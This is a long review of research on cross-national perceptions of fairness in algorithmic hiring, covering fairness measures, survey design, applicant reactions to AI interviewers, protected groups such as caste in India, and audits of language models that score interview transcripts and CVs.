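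Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the explanation is universalism, the French political tradition in which all citizens are equal under the state. This is a bit odd, because universalism could just as easily lead people to say that a recruiter should ignore gender, and selecting 30 men and 30 women requires paying close attention to it. The article they cite in support is about French feminists who, in the words of its title, had to "renegotiate" universalism in their campaign for gender parity.

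French affirmative action seems a more natural explanation, since people used to gender quotas may find equal numbers familiar. The paper mentions affirmative action, but to explain why people in their twenties chose equal number more often. The Japanese results count against this explanation, because Japanese respondents preferred equal opportunity even though, according to the same paper, their government often uses quotas that set the same target whatever the make-up of the applicant pool. The survey did not ask about quotas or universalism, so both explanations are guesses.

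### Studies within one country

Most research on this question comes from the United States. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of whether people see algorithms' decisions as fair. Of these, 23 were done in the United States, two each in Britain and the Netherlands, and one each in Germany, South Korea and China. Only four covered several countries, and five had no stated country. The review covers all kinds of fairness perception, and the choice between measures is a small part of that. Its search ended in March 2021, but Sasaki and colleagues' later list of ten related studies also comes mostly from the United States, with eight studies from there, one apparently from Germany and one of unknown origin.

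The preferred measure differs across these studies, even when the participants are similar. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) inferred people's preferences from their choices instead of asking about measures directly. They recruited 100 online workers for each of two scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer. Participants saw two algorithms' predictions for the same ten people, along with what was actually true of each person, and said which algorithm discriminated more. After each answer, software chose the next pair to narrow down which of four measures best matched the participant's choices, using at most 20 pairs. Demographic parity matched best in both scenarios, although the researchers had expected people to focus on error rates for crime and on accuracy for cancer.

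This method avoids the problem of misleading names and explanations. It may still favour simple measures, because counting the positive predictions for each group in a picture of ten people is easier than comparing error rates. However, demographic parity still came out ahead when the researchers calculated and displayed each measure for participants.

Demographic parity has had less support in hiring. Sengewald, Schlichter and colleagues (2023), in *Human perceptions of fairness*, surveyed 258 people about an algorithm that sends out interview invitations. Respondents considered demographic parity less fair than a more complex measure that accounts for whether the people invited were eligible. This fits Sasaki and colleagues' results for Japan and the United States better than their result for France. Merit would also plausibly matter more to people thinking about a job than to people thinking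 about a cancer diagnosis.

Neither result means much if people would have preferred a measure they weren't offered. Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, showed 575 full-time workers in the United States a job advertisement from a company that screens applicants with AI. One group read that the algorithm ignored characteristics such as race and gender. A second group read that it ensured similar selection rates for black and white applicants (demographic parity), and a third that it ensured similar selection rates for qualified black and white applicants (equal opportunity). A control group read only a general promise of fairness. On a five-point scale for procedural fairness, ignoring these characteristics scored 3.57, compared with 3.35 for the control group, 3.39 for equal opportunity and 3.31 for demographic parity.

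Fairness through unawareness was the most popular approach, despite its weakness in practice. Morse and colleagues' results are less informative about the other two measures, because participants did not understand the descriptions. People who had read about demographic parity were not significantly more likely than the control group to agree that the algorithm ensured equal outcomes for different groups, and the equal opportunity description failed a similar check.

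Burda and van Otterloo (2026), in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, also found broad support for excluding sensitive attributes. They translated six approaches to fairness into 12 plain statements about hiring and asked 51 people to rate them. Respondents also broadly supported equal error rates but were divided over demographic parity when base rates differ. With so few respondents, the study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as an opinion poll.

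Sasaki and colleagues didn't offer ignoring gender as an option, although people could write it in under "a different rule". Many respondents in Japan rejected all four measures for the art prize, and some made a similar point, commenting that the teacher shouldn't consider pupils' parents at all. It's quite possible that an explicit option to ignore gender would have been the most popular choice in several countries, and that the differences over the four measures reflect people's second choices.

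People with more freedom to choose also mix measures. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants assessed a system for credit decisions using eight ready-made measures or one of their own design. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, a custom measure 28 times, equal opportunity 20 times and equalised odds 10 times. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. One participant used four different measures for four attributes, including equal opportunity for foreign workers and a form of demographic parity for gender. A survey that allowed only one measure per scenario would have recorded only one of these four choices.

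Hiring professionals also distinguish between what is fair and what they could use. In *It's the most fair thing to do*, Sarkar and Liem (2024) interviewed 17 people involved in hiring in the Netherlands about five formal notions of fairness. The interviewees understood many of them well, but their views of a notion's fairness, its effect on diversity and its practicality often differed. The researchers had to leave out any notion that requires knowing which rejected applicants were actually good, because organisations told them they couldn't follow people after rejecting them. This excluded equal opportunity, the measure that Japanese and American respondents favoured.

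How well people understand a fairness measure also affects their opinion of it. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) reports two surveys in the United States, with 147 and 349 people. Sasaki and colleagues adapted their three scenarios from the first survey. In the second, each participant read one hiring rule, answered nine questions about it and said whether they liked it. People who understood their rule poorly tended to object to it less. This might explain why French respondents, who had the lowest pass rate, accepted all four measures about equally, but it doesn't explain why Americans with a similar pass rate were more critical of equal number.

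The same study undermines one of Sasaki and colleagues' explanations. To explain why Americans chose equal opportunity when earlier studies favoured other measures, they say Saha and colleagues found that people have difficulty understanding equalised odds. But Saha and colleagues' participants had the most difficulty with equal opportunity itself, worded in terms of the qualified people whom the employer misses. Equal rates of missing qualified people are mathematically the same as equal rates of selecting them, so how well people understand a measure can evidently depend on how it is worded.

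### Measurement equivalence and a better survey

If wording, options and scenarios can change which measure people prefer within one country, researchers comparing countries need to ask everyone the same questions. Sasaki and colleagues' survey did this, which was its main strength, and separate national studies can't replace it. The translated questions must also have measurement equivalence, meaning that respondents in each country understand them the same way and that people with the same view give the same answer.

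For ratings, a simple model shows what this involves:

$$x = \tau_c + \lambda_c \eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a person's rating of a measure, $\eta$ is how much they really favour it, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. For country $c$, $\tau_c$ is the general tendency to give high or low ratings, and $\lambda_c$ is how strongly people's real views affect their ratings. Average ratings are comparable between countries only if $\tau_c$ and $\lambda_c$ are the same in every country.

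Comparing two measures within a country is safer because $\tau_c$ cancels out, as it did with trust in AI and trust in people, but $\lambda_c$ remains. The flat French ratings could mean that French respondents like all four measures equally. They could also mean that $\lambda_c$ is small in France because people there avoid the ends of the scale or didn't understand the measures well enough to have separate opinions on them. Alkhathlan, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Exploring “Just Noticeable” Group Fairness in Rankings*, similarly criticise rating scales because participants can interpret them differently.

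Asking people to pick one measure avoids the scale, but they may still interpret words such as "qualified" differently. In the hiring scenario, respondents learn that men have sold more in the past but not why. Respondents in one country might assume that the men were better at selling, and those in another that managers gave men the best customers. Tong and colleagues found that beliefs about the cause of a difference affect judgments of fairness, at least in medicine. People in two countries could therefore choose different measures even if they agreed on what would be fair under each explanation.

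A better survey would show people results instead of names. In the earlier example of 200 men and 100 women applying for 60 places, respondents could choose between hiring 30 men and 30 women, 40 and 20, or 50 and 10, shown in random order with the number of qualified people in each group. With a perfect screener, these correspond to equal number, demographic parity and equal opportunity respectively. One such question wouldn't be enough. Researchers need to vary the applicant pool to tell equal number from demographic parity, since both would mean hiring 30 of each if 150 men and 150 women applied. They also need some examples in which the screener makes mistakes, to separate equal opportunity from equalised odds.

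Researchers could vary the stated reason for the gap in qualifications in the same way. This is called a factorial survey, and some evidence suggests it works for questions of fairness. In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) compared people's answers about imaginary cases with their choices in an experiment that could determine a real person's monthly earnings, from $500 to $5,700. The results were nearly identical, and the preferences were stable over time. Dividing income differs from hiring, so a hiring survey would still have to check stability by asking some people the same questions again a few weeks later.

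The list of options should include ignoring gender, and show how many men and women the employer would hire as a result. Interviews before the survey would also help. When Saha and colleagues piloted their questionnaire in interviews, they found that some people were applying their own idea of fairness instead of the rule they were given. Researchers would need to repeat such interviews in every country and language, because a sentence that is confusing in French may be clear in Japanese. If French respondents still chose 30 men and 30 women when the names were removed and the order was random, that would be much better evidence that they favour equal numbers.

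## Experiments on how applicants in different countries react

Job applicants in different countries like and dislike mostly the same selection methods, but there is far less evidence on whether they react alike to hiring algorithms. When Swiss and Indian students did the same mock interviews, the Indian students rated a human interviewer as much fairer than an avatar, while the Swiss students rated the two almost equally. Culture is only one possible reason for the difference.

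Participants in these experiments go through a hiring procedure, or imagine doing so, and then rate how fair it was and how they were treated. Their ratings mostly concern procedural and interpersonal justice. People who agree about both can still disagree about how many men and women an employer should hire.

### Preferences for selection methods

The strongest evidence that applicants in different countries react similarly is a 2010 meta-analysis by Anderson, Salgado and Hülsheger, which combined 38 samples from 17 countries on how applicants feel about ten selection methods. The methods fell into three tiers, and the pattern was similar across countries. *Applicant Perspectives During Selection* (McCarthy, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) cites the meta-analysis in support of the leading theory of applicant reactions, which explains them by whether the process follows rules of fair procedure,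 such as testing things that matter for the job.

| Tier | Methods |
|---|---|
| Most preferred | Work samples, interviews |
| Viewed favourably | CVs, cognitive tests, references, questionnaires about life history, personality questionnaires |
| Least preferred | Honesty tests, personal contacts, handwriting analysis |

Applicants also tended to prefer methods that predict job performance well and methods that employers around the world commonly use. They may recognize which methods work, or may just accept what they are used to. If familiarity is the reason, opinions of AI interviews could improve as more employers adopt them. The meta-analysis can't settle this because none of the ten methods it covered was a hiring algorithm.

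Thirty-eight samples from 17 countries average just over two per country, which is little evidence about any one of them. Research on interviews is also geographically skewed, and SIOP, a professional body for work psychologists, describes much of the research on best practice as "Western-centric".

A shared ranking can also hide large differences in how strongly people react. Suppose that applicants in country $c$ give method $m$ the rating

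$$r_{mc} = a_c + b_c\,q_m$$

Here $q_m$ is how good people everywhere think the method is, $a_c$ is how generous the country's applicants are with their ratings, and $b_c$ is how far apart they rate good and bad methods. As long as $b_c$ is positive, every country ranks the methods identically, and the correlation between any two countries' ratings is 1. But if $b_c$ is three times as large in one country as in another, replacing a popular method with an unpopular one lowers ratings three times as much in the first country.

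Agreement about methods doesn't imply agreement about outcomes either. French and Japanese applicants could all think that a trial sales call is the fairest test for a sales job. If 100 of 200 men and 20 of 100 women pass it, an employer with 60 places could still hire either 40 men and 20 women or 50 men and 10 women, without taking anyone who failed. Sasaki and colleagues asked French and Japanese respondents about a similar case, and the two groups leaned towards different measures of fairness. A better test wouldn't have resolved that difference.

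*The interviewer is a machine!* (Kleinlogel, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2023) reviews other cross-national research on selection, in which some studies found similar reactions in different countries and others found differences. By far the largest study it describes is *Global differences in applicant reactions to virtual interview synchronicity* (Griswold, Phillips and colleagues, 2022), with 644,905 interviewees from 46 countries. They either spoke to an interviewer live by video or recorded their answers without an interviewer present. Overall, they were more satisfied with the live interview and thought it more effective.

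Griswold and colleagues then compared these ratings with national scores for culture. People from countries with high "uncertainty avoidance" (discomfort with unfamiliar situations) gave the live interview higher ratings for effectiveness than people from other countries did. People were more satisfied with live interviews in countries that score as more traditional and in those that attach less importance to leisure and enjoyment.

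The sample is very large, but each country has only one score for each aspect of culture, so the comparison effectively has 46 data points. Countries with high uncertainty avoidance may also differ from the rest in wealth, internet speed or the kinds of job on offer, and these influences are hard to separate with only 46 countries. The ratings measured effectiveness and satisfaction, and an applicant can be dissatisfied with an interview without thinking it unfair.

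### Imagined algorithms

Experiments within one country give an idea of how strongly people can react to a hiring algorithm. In *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues ran four such experiments with crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all using vignettes (short descriptions of an imaginary situation). The participants were more often female, white and highly educated than the US population.

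In the first experiment, 249 participants read a job advertisement and imagined that they were qualified and wanted to apply. Some read that the hiring manager would screen the CVs, some that an algorithm would do it without the manager, and the rest that the manager would do it with an algorithm's help. They then rated the process from 0 (extremely unfair) to 10 (extremely fair). The manager alone scored 7.95, the manager with an algorithm 4.97, and the algorithm alone 3.79. Involving the manager therefore closed only about 28% of the gap between the algorithm alone and the manager alone.

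These are very large differences for an experiment that changed a few sentences. Another 160 people failed the attention checks, but including them gave similar results. The findings are compatible with the Ipsos polls, even though people in those polls usually trust AI at least as much as humans not to discriminate. Someone can believe that an algorithm ignores race and gender and still resent having a machine read their CV.

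In the second experiment, participants objected to algorithmic decisions even when they were shortlisted. They learned whether they had made the shortlist before they learned whether a manager or an algorithm had decided. Those shortlisted by a manager rated the process 7.30, compared with 5.11 for those shortlisted by an algorithm. Participants shortlisted by an algorithm found the process about as fair as those rejected by a person did, with no statistically significant difference.

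Lavanchy and colleagues suspected that people expect an algorithm to miss what is unique about them. In the third experiment, this belief accounted for roughly half of the fairness gap between human and algorithm under a standard statistical method, and 31% under a more cautious one. Neither figure proves that the belief causes the gap, since people who already dislike algorithms might rate them poorly on everything. The fourth experiment therefore tried to change the belief by telling some participants that the screener could understand the meaning and nuances of a CV. This narrowed the gap by about 1.1 points, although the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Part of the narrowing came from participants rating the human lower after reading the same description.

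Explaining the decision itself may work better. In a vignette study of four hiring scenarios with a sample of 921, explanations improved ratings of the outcome, the process and interpersonal treatment, whether a person or an AI had decided. McCarthy and colleagues similarly found, in a review of 145 studies of applicant reactions, that relevance to the job, explanations and feedback had the most consistent links to perceived fairness.

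Vignettes are good at isolating a cause because researchers randomly assign participants to versions that differ only in the sentences being tested. They are also cheap enough to repeat in many countries. But they measure how people react to the *idea* of an algorithm, which depends on what they imagine. Lavanchy and colleagues deliberately gave most participants no details of how the algorithm worked, reasoning that real applicants rarely get any. If Americans picture a crude keyword filter and Indians picture something like a chatbot, the two groups could rate identical text differently even if they share the same standards of fairness.

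Imagining an interview may also produce harsher judgments than taking part in one. Kleinlogel and colleagues compare three earlier studies of recorded interviews. In two, by Langer and colleagues, people rated recorded and live video interviews as about equally fair. The third, by Basch and colleagues, was the only one in which participants just imagined the interviews, and they rated the recorded one as less fair. Three studies are too few to establish a rule, and these differed in other ways too, but the pattern is a reason to interpret Lavanchy and colleagues' four-point gap cautiously.

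### The same interview in Switzerland and India

Kleinlogel and colleagues ran actual interviews with 299 male students, 148 at a Swiss university and 151 at an Indian one, who had signed up to practise for job interviews. They randomly assigned each student to meet a human interviewer in person, answer an avatar on a screen, or read written questions and record his answers. Every student got five questions and no preparation time. The avatar followed a fixed script, and human raters later marked all the recordings, so the experiment did not test automated evaluation of the answers.

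Students rated the interviews on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | Swiss: human | Swiss: avatar | Swiss: text | Indian: human | Indian: avatar | Indian: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3.17 | 3.15 | 2.74 | 3.89 | 3.18 | 3.14 |
| Opportunity to show ability | 3.04 | 2.69 | 2.54 | 3.42 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Effectiveness | 3.15 | 2.82 | 2.83 | 3.63 | 3.12 | 3.15 |
| Own performance | 3.14 | 2.80 | 2.84 | 3.52 | 3.15 | 3.22 |

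Both groups put the human first on every row. On fairness they even ranked all three interviews in the same order, so a study of rankings would have found perfect agreement. The sizes of the gaps were quite different, though. To measure how country changes the reaction to the avatar, subtract one country's gap from the other's:

$$\Delta = (3.89 - 3.18) - (3.17 - 3.15) = 0.69$$

The Indian students' fairness ratings fell by 0.69 points more than the Swiss students' did when an avatar replaced the human. For written questions, they fell by only 0.32 points more.

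Indian students were also more positive about all three interviews taken together. Agreement bias can't easily explain this. Four of the six statements about effectiveness were negative, so a student who strongly agreed with all six would have scored 2.33, well below the Indian averages. Indian students were also less likely to agree that they hadn't known how to behave in the interview.

How much weight can the 0.69 bear? With about 50 students in each group, its margin of error is roughly 0.47 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2. Kleinlogel and colleagues also tested eight outcomes for a difference between countries in the effect of the interview method. Only fairness showed one, with a p-value of 0.032. If country made no difference to anything and the eight tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance of getting at least one p-value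 that low. (The outcomes overlap, so the real chance is probably somewhat lower.)

A bigger problem is that only one research assistant played the interviewer in Switzerland and only one in India. Both learned the same script and tried to keep a neutral expression, but if the assistant in India was simply warmer, Indian students would have rated the human interview as fairer for reasons unrelated to their culture. The experiment needed several interviewers in each country, since adding more students would not fix this.

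Theories of culture don't help much either. Switzerland scores higher than India on uncertainty avoidance, which should make Swiss students warier of avatars. But it also scores as more future-oriented and more indulgent, which should make them less wary, going by Griswold and colleagues' results. Kleinlogel and colleagues noted this conflict before presenting their results and treated the question as exploratory. A simpler guess is that the Indian students trusted human interviewers more, which would match the high trust in people in the Ipsos poll. The Swiss students liked the avatar no better than the Indian students did, but they were less impressed by the human interviewer.

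The two countries had similar results on the other outcomes. Facing an avatar instead of a person lowered students' ratings of their own performance by 0.34 points in Switzerland and 0.37 in India. Raters who watched the recordings found no significant difference in overall performance between the three types of interview in either country. However, students who faced an avatar or written questions got lower marks when asked to introduce themselves at the start. An employer who screens applicants with a single recorded introduction might therefore disadvantage them compared with people interviewed in person.

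The study is too small to rule out moderate differences between the two student groups, though it can rule out very large ones. The participants were also male students with an average age of 22 and little experience of job interviews. Women in either country who expect human interviewers to be biased might prefer the avatar.

### Germany, India and a three-country sample

A second experiment with Indian participants compared their reactions to AI evaluation with those of Germans, using a vignette about personnel selection (Moritz, Zahs and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of AI Usage in HRM on Interpersonal Justice*). The researchers expected AI evaluation to make the employer seem less respectful of applicants but the process seem more innovative. They also expected both effects to differ in strength between the countries. AI did make the process seem more innovative, and more so in Germany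 than in India.

The abstract reports no result for interpersonal justice, so it provides no evidence on whether Germans and Indians differ in how respectful they find AI evaluation. The innovativeness result can't answer that question, because an applicant could find the same video interview both innovative and demeaning. That result may not reflect attitudes to fairness or to AI either. If German participants thought AI hiring was rarer than Indian participants did, they would find it more innovative.

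A study isn't cross-cultural just because its participants come from several countries. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 215 people recruited in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. Each participant spoke with a realistic avatar in a short interview for an imaginary customer-support job. A large language model generated the avatar's replies. The avatar was black or white and male or female, so it shared the participant's race, gender, both or neither. Everyone then received the same rejection.

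Participants whose avatar was of a different race were more likely to think that their ethnicity had influenced their treatment, averaging 2.19 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.82 for those whose avatar was of the same race. Ratings of distributive justice were about 2.9 when the avatar matched the participant on both race and gender or on neither, but about 2.6 when it matched on only one. Trust in the avatar, measured before the rejection, didn't depend on matching.

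The rejection was fixed in advance, so none of the four fairness measures would differ between these groups. The avatar's face alone changed how fair the process seemed. But each combination of race and gender had only one avatar, so something else about a particular face, such as how friendly it looked, could have contributed.

Lau and colleagues report no comparison between Britain, Germany and America, and their sample was too small to detect any but a very large difference. Even if it had been split equally, each country would have had about 36 people with a matching avatar and 36 with a mismatched one. The effect of a racial mismatch would then have had to differ between two countries by about 0.77 points, twice the overall effect, to be statistically significant. All participants also spoke fluent English and heard an American accent, which probably made the national groups more alike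 than their populations are.

### What real applicants do

Applicants who rate a hiring process as unfair don't necessarily withdraw from it. McCarthy and colleagues collected correlations between perceived fairness and what applicants said or did afterwards. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Linked to perceived fairness | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Willingness to recommend the employer | 0.46 |
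| Intention to accept a job offer | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Actually accepting a job offer | 0.12 |

Suppose that half of applicants think the process was fair and that half of all offers are accepted. A value of 0.12 would then mean an acceptance rate of 56% among those who thought the process fair and 44% among the rest. An employer would notice that difference, but it is much smaller than the differences in what people say. Applicants who need a job may well take it from a company whose hiring process they disliked.

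Perceptions can also affect who applies. Lau and colleagues cite an experiment by Ip, published in 2025, in which knowing about an algorithm's gender bias could deter qualified women from applying. The employer's figures would not include those women, so a system could satisfy equal opportunity among its applicants after deterring many of the people the measure should protect.

Applicants reacted much more favourably to AI in the largest experiment on AI interviews than in the vignettes. The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that was hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every case. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI, and applicants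 rated the two kinds of interview about equally.

The Philippine experiment differs from Lavanchy and colleagues' in almost every respect, not just country. Its applicants wanted a real job and went through the interview instead of imagining it. Its AI only asked the questions, whereas the algorithm in the vignettes either chose the shortlist or helped a manager choose it. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the results, so the two experiments don't establish that Filipinos welcome AI interviewers and Americans don't.

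The 78% isn't purely a measure of perceived fairness either, because applicants could think a human interview was fairer and still choose the AI. Some may have found the AI more convenient or felt less nervous talking to a machine. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose it, perhaps because they expected a human recruiter to be harder to impress.

A field experiment in one country can show convincingly what happens when an employer there changes its interviewer, but without a second country for comparison, it can't show whether the country matters, however many people take part. To test that, an employer hiring for the same job in two countries would have to use the same software and the same random assignment in both. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the margin of error on a comparison like the Swiss and Indian one would shrink from about 0.47 points to about 0.11.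 Offering applicants a choice of interviewer would also avoid a problem that affects every rating in these studies, because researchers can count how many people choose the AI without having to find words for "fair" that mean the same thing in both languages.

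## Which groups should be protected: interviews and system tests

Most of the studies described so far compared men with women, or black people with white people. Using the same comparisons elsewhere means choosing whom to protect, and people in other countries might choose differently. Indian researchers and activists treated caste as a high priority, while Danish job seekers who felt unfairly treated mostly suspected that their age was the reason. In tests set in Singapore, language models tended to prefer CVs that suggested a Chinese or Caucasian applicant over those that suggested a Malay or Indian one. An audit that tested only gender and names associated with black or white people would miss all three problems.

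### Caste, missing data and quotas in India

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 experts, 24 of them in India. The experts included 11 computer scientists, nine activists and six specialists in law and public policy, and all had worked with marginalised communities or on social justice for at least ten years. The researchers, who worked at Google, also analysed Indian news reports, policy documents and AI systems in use. The study covers AI in general, including lending apps and policing, so applying it to hiring requires some extrapolation.

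Fairness measures need accurate records, but the interviewees described Indian records that leave some people out and misidentify others. At the time, half of India's population had no internet access, mainly women, rural people and Adivasis (members of indigenous tribes). These people couldn't apply through an online hiring system, so its fairness figures would leave them out. Women often borrow phones, so software that treats each phone number as one person can mix up two people's records. Male heads of household sometimes answer surveys for women, and the data collectors record the answers as the women's own.

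The groups at risk differ too. Caste is a ranked social identity that people inherit at birth, with Dalits at the bottom of the hierarchy. Sambasivan and colleagues list it alongside several other lines of disadvantage, each with signals that software could pick up:

| Line of disadvantage | Share of India's population | Possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | Dalits 17%, Adivasis 8%, "Other Backward Classes" 40% | Surname, occupation, neighbourhood, language, skin tone |
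| Religion | Muslims 14%, other minorities 6% | Name, neighbourhood, clothing, language |
| Class | 30% below the poverty line | Mother tongue, literacy, type of phone |
| Disability | At least 5% to 8% | Speech patterns, facial features, movement |
| Ethnicity | People from the north-east 4% | Name, home state, mother tongue, facial features |

Signals that work in one country can mislead in another. American postcodes often reveal race because of past segregation, but many Indian postcodes contain slums next to expensive houses. Signals can also change meaning within India. One interviewee pointed out that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but in a village its owner may be the richest person there.

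Nearly all the interviewees brought up reservations, India's system of quotas for disadvantaged groups, as a way to make algorithms fair. A reservation doesn't match any of the four fairness measures. Suppose that 300 people, including 30 Dalits, apply for 60 places, and a quota reserves nine places for Dalits. Demographic parity would give Dalits six places, and equal number would give them 30. If the employer selects exactly nine Dalits, it accepts 30% of the Dalit applicants and about 19% of everyone else. An auditor checking demographic parity would report a bias against the majority, even though the system had done what the quota intended.

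Choosing a better measure won't help people who have no way to complain. Interviewees said Indian users had practically no recourse, partly because AI systems had replaced the local officials and front-line workers who used to sort out problems. Sambasivan and colleagues contrast this with the United States, where public datasets, active journalists and fairly responsive companies helped bring about bans on facial recognition. They argue that adjusting a model for India without changing these conditions could be "window dressing".

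The researchers chose these 36 people for their work with marginalised groups and found some of them through personal contacts. Their interviews are therefore good evidence of which groups suffer and how, but not of what most Indians think. Most Indian respondents in the Ipsos poll trusted AI not to discriminate, while Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees described high trust in automation as part of the problem. Both can be accurate, since people may trust an unfair system.

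### Interviews in Denmark and a questionnaire in Bangladesh

People who work in recruitment emphasise different things. For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people about hiring through Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal: 10 recruiters, 16 other Jobindex employees, nine job seekers and representatives of five companies. Jobindex's software suggests candidates from a database of more than 160,000 CVs, and recruiters then decide whom to contact.

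The researchers first surveyed 246 job seekers to find people to interview, and 74 reported discrimination or unfair treatment. Age was by far the most commonly suspected cause, followed by gender. The survey's six possible causes didn't include disability or religion, so even a study designed to identify which groups are treated unfairly can miss some of them.

Jobindex staff gave examples that support the job seekers' suspicions. Some client companies said they didn't want recent graduates or people close to retirement. Others didn't want women who had small children or might soon take maternity leave. Checking for gender and age bias separately could miss that last preference.

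Most interviewees thought fairness meant treating qualified people equally, whatever their age, gender or origin. One job seeker argued that a shortlist of nurses should contain more women than men, because more nurses are women. Kaya and Bogers combined such views into a definition in which every qualified candidate has the same chance of coming to a recruiter's attention, being contacted or applying. This is stricter than equal opportunity, which only requires equal rates for groups. Only one of the 40 interviewees fully supported equal quotas, and another thought they might be necessary in some fields.

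The support for quotas in the Indian interviews and for merit in the Danish ones may reflect the participants' work rather than their nationality. The Indian study recruited experts on social justice, while 26 of the 40 people in the Danish study worked for a company that matches qualifications to jobs. Indian recruiters and Danish activists might have given roughly the opposite answers. Interviews like these can show that a view exists in a country and why people hold it, but not how common it is.

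A survey could do that, and Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) have designed one for Bangladesh in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*. They aim to question 450 to 500 people in Bangla and English, at least a quarter of them from rural areas. Paper forms and spoken help should reach some of the people whom online panels miss. When they described the project, they had tested the questionnaire on only eight to ten people and were still collecting responses. They mention preliminary findings, such as concern about bias, but give no figures. The questionnaire's five scenarios cover ride-sharing, beauty filters, advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants, but not hiring. So the project doesn't yet provide evidence of what Bangladeshis think about hiring algorithms.

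### British and Indian interviews scored by the same models

Interviews can suggest which groups to worry about, but a test is needed to find out whether a particular model disadvantages them. Rao and colleagues asked 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the United Kingdom and Ireland to record answers to five general interview questions. Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. Technical problems reduced the sample to 99 Indian and 95 British transcripts. (The original British group included four Irish and three American participants.) OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now old models, then scored each transcript from 1 to 5 on four traits.

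Indian transcripts generally received lower scores. On hireability, positive impression and storytelling, the Indian medians ranged from 2 to 2.75 and the British ones from 2.75 to 3.25. The published test statistics also reveal how much the two groups overlapped. Rao and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every Indian transcript with every British one. Its statistic $U$ counts the pairs in which the Indian transcript scored higher, with ties counting as half. The share of pairs won by the British transcript is therefore

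$$1 - \frac{U}{99 \times 95}$$

| Trait | British transcript wins, GPT-4o | British transcript wins, Gemini | British advantage after adjusting for language (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 76% | 80% | 0.44 |
| Positive impression | 77% | 80% | 0.49 |
| Self-promotion | 61% | 53% | 0.28 |
| Storytelling | 79% | 75% | 0.83 |

If the groups did not differ, each share of wins would be about 50%. Only Gemini's result for self-promotion was close enough to 50% that chance could explain it.

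The last column comes from a regression that adjusts for vocabulary, sentence length, ease of reading, and the use of hesitant or assertive words. Rao and colleagues conclude from it that the models reward sophisticated vocabulary but penalise long sentences, which could hurt people used to formal Indian English. The second half of that conclusion looks wrong. The readability score they used already includes sentence length:

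$$\text{FRE} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\text{ASL} - 84.6\,\text{ASW}$$

ASL is the average number of words per sentence, and ASW is the average number of syllables per word. In the regression for hireability, each extra word per sentence lowers the score by 0.014 directly, but it also makes the text harder to read, which raises the score by $0.016 \times 1.015$, or about 0.016. The two effects nearly cancel out, so sentence length hardly matters, and the same is true for the other three traits. An extra tenth of a syllable per word adds about 0.14 points for hireability. If the models have a preference about style here, it is for longer words.

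Differences between the two samples might explain the 0.44 points that remain after the adjustment. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 from one university, whereas half of the British participants were 30 or older. Older people have had more time to collect stories about solving problems at work, and storytelling is the trait with the largest adjusted gap. The British participants were also native English speakers, and the transcription software may have made more mistakes with Indian accents. However, the researchers checked 30% of the transcripts and found that most errors involved names. No human recruiters scored the same answers, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in the quality of the answers. The study gives good reason to test a model before using it to screen Indian applicants, but it doesn't prove that these two models were biased against them.

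### Identity and speaking style

Two quite different faults could produce a gap like this one. Write $S(c, s, i)$ for the score that a model gives to an answer with content $c$, in speaking style $s$, from someone with apparent identity $i$. Then

$$\text{identity gap} = S(c, s, i_1) - S(c, s, i_2)$$

$$\text{style gap} = S(c, s_1, i) - S(c, s_2, i)$$

A model has an identity gap if it scores the same words differently when the candidate's name changes, and a style gap if its score for the same experience depends on how the candidate describes it. The British and Indian transcripts differed in both content and style, so comparing them can't isolate either gap. Hiding the names removed the most obvious source of an identity gap, though the models might still have inferred where candidates came from.

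Employers can reduce an identity gap by hiding names, but this does nothing about a style gap. They also might not want to remove a style gap completely. Someone who will spend all day on the phone to British customers needs to be easy for them to understand, but being harder for them to understand is a poor reason to reject a programmer.

Rao and colleagues tested for an identity gap by giving each of 50 of the Indian transcripts eight names in turn, one for each combination of male or female, North or South Indian, and upper or lower caste. Only GPT-4o scored these versions. Neither caste nor region had a statistically significant effect. Gender had small effects on hireability and positive impression, but they disappeared in follow-up comparisons.

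Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, separated identity from wording for gender. They made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with identical work histories, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

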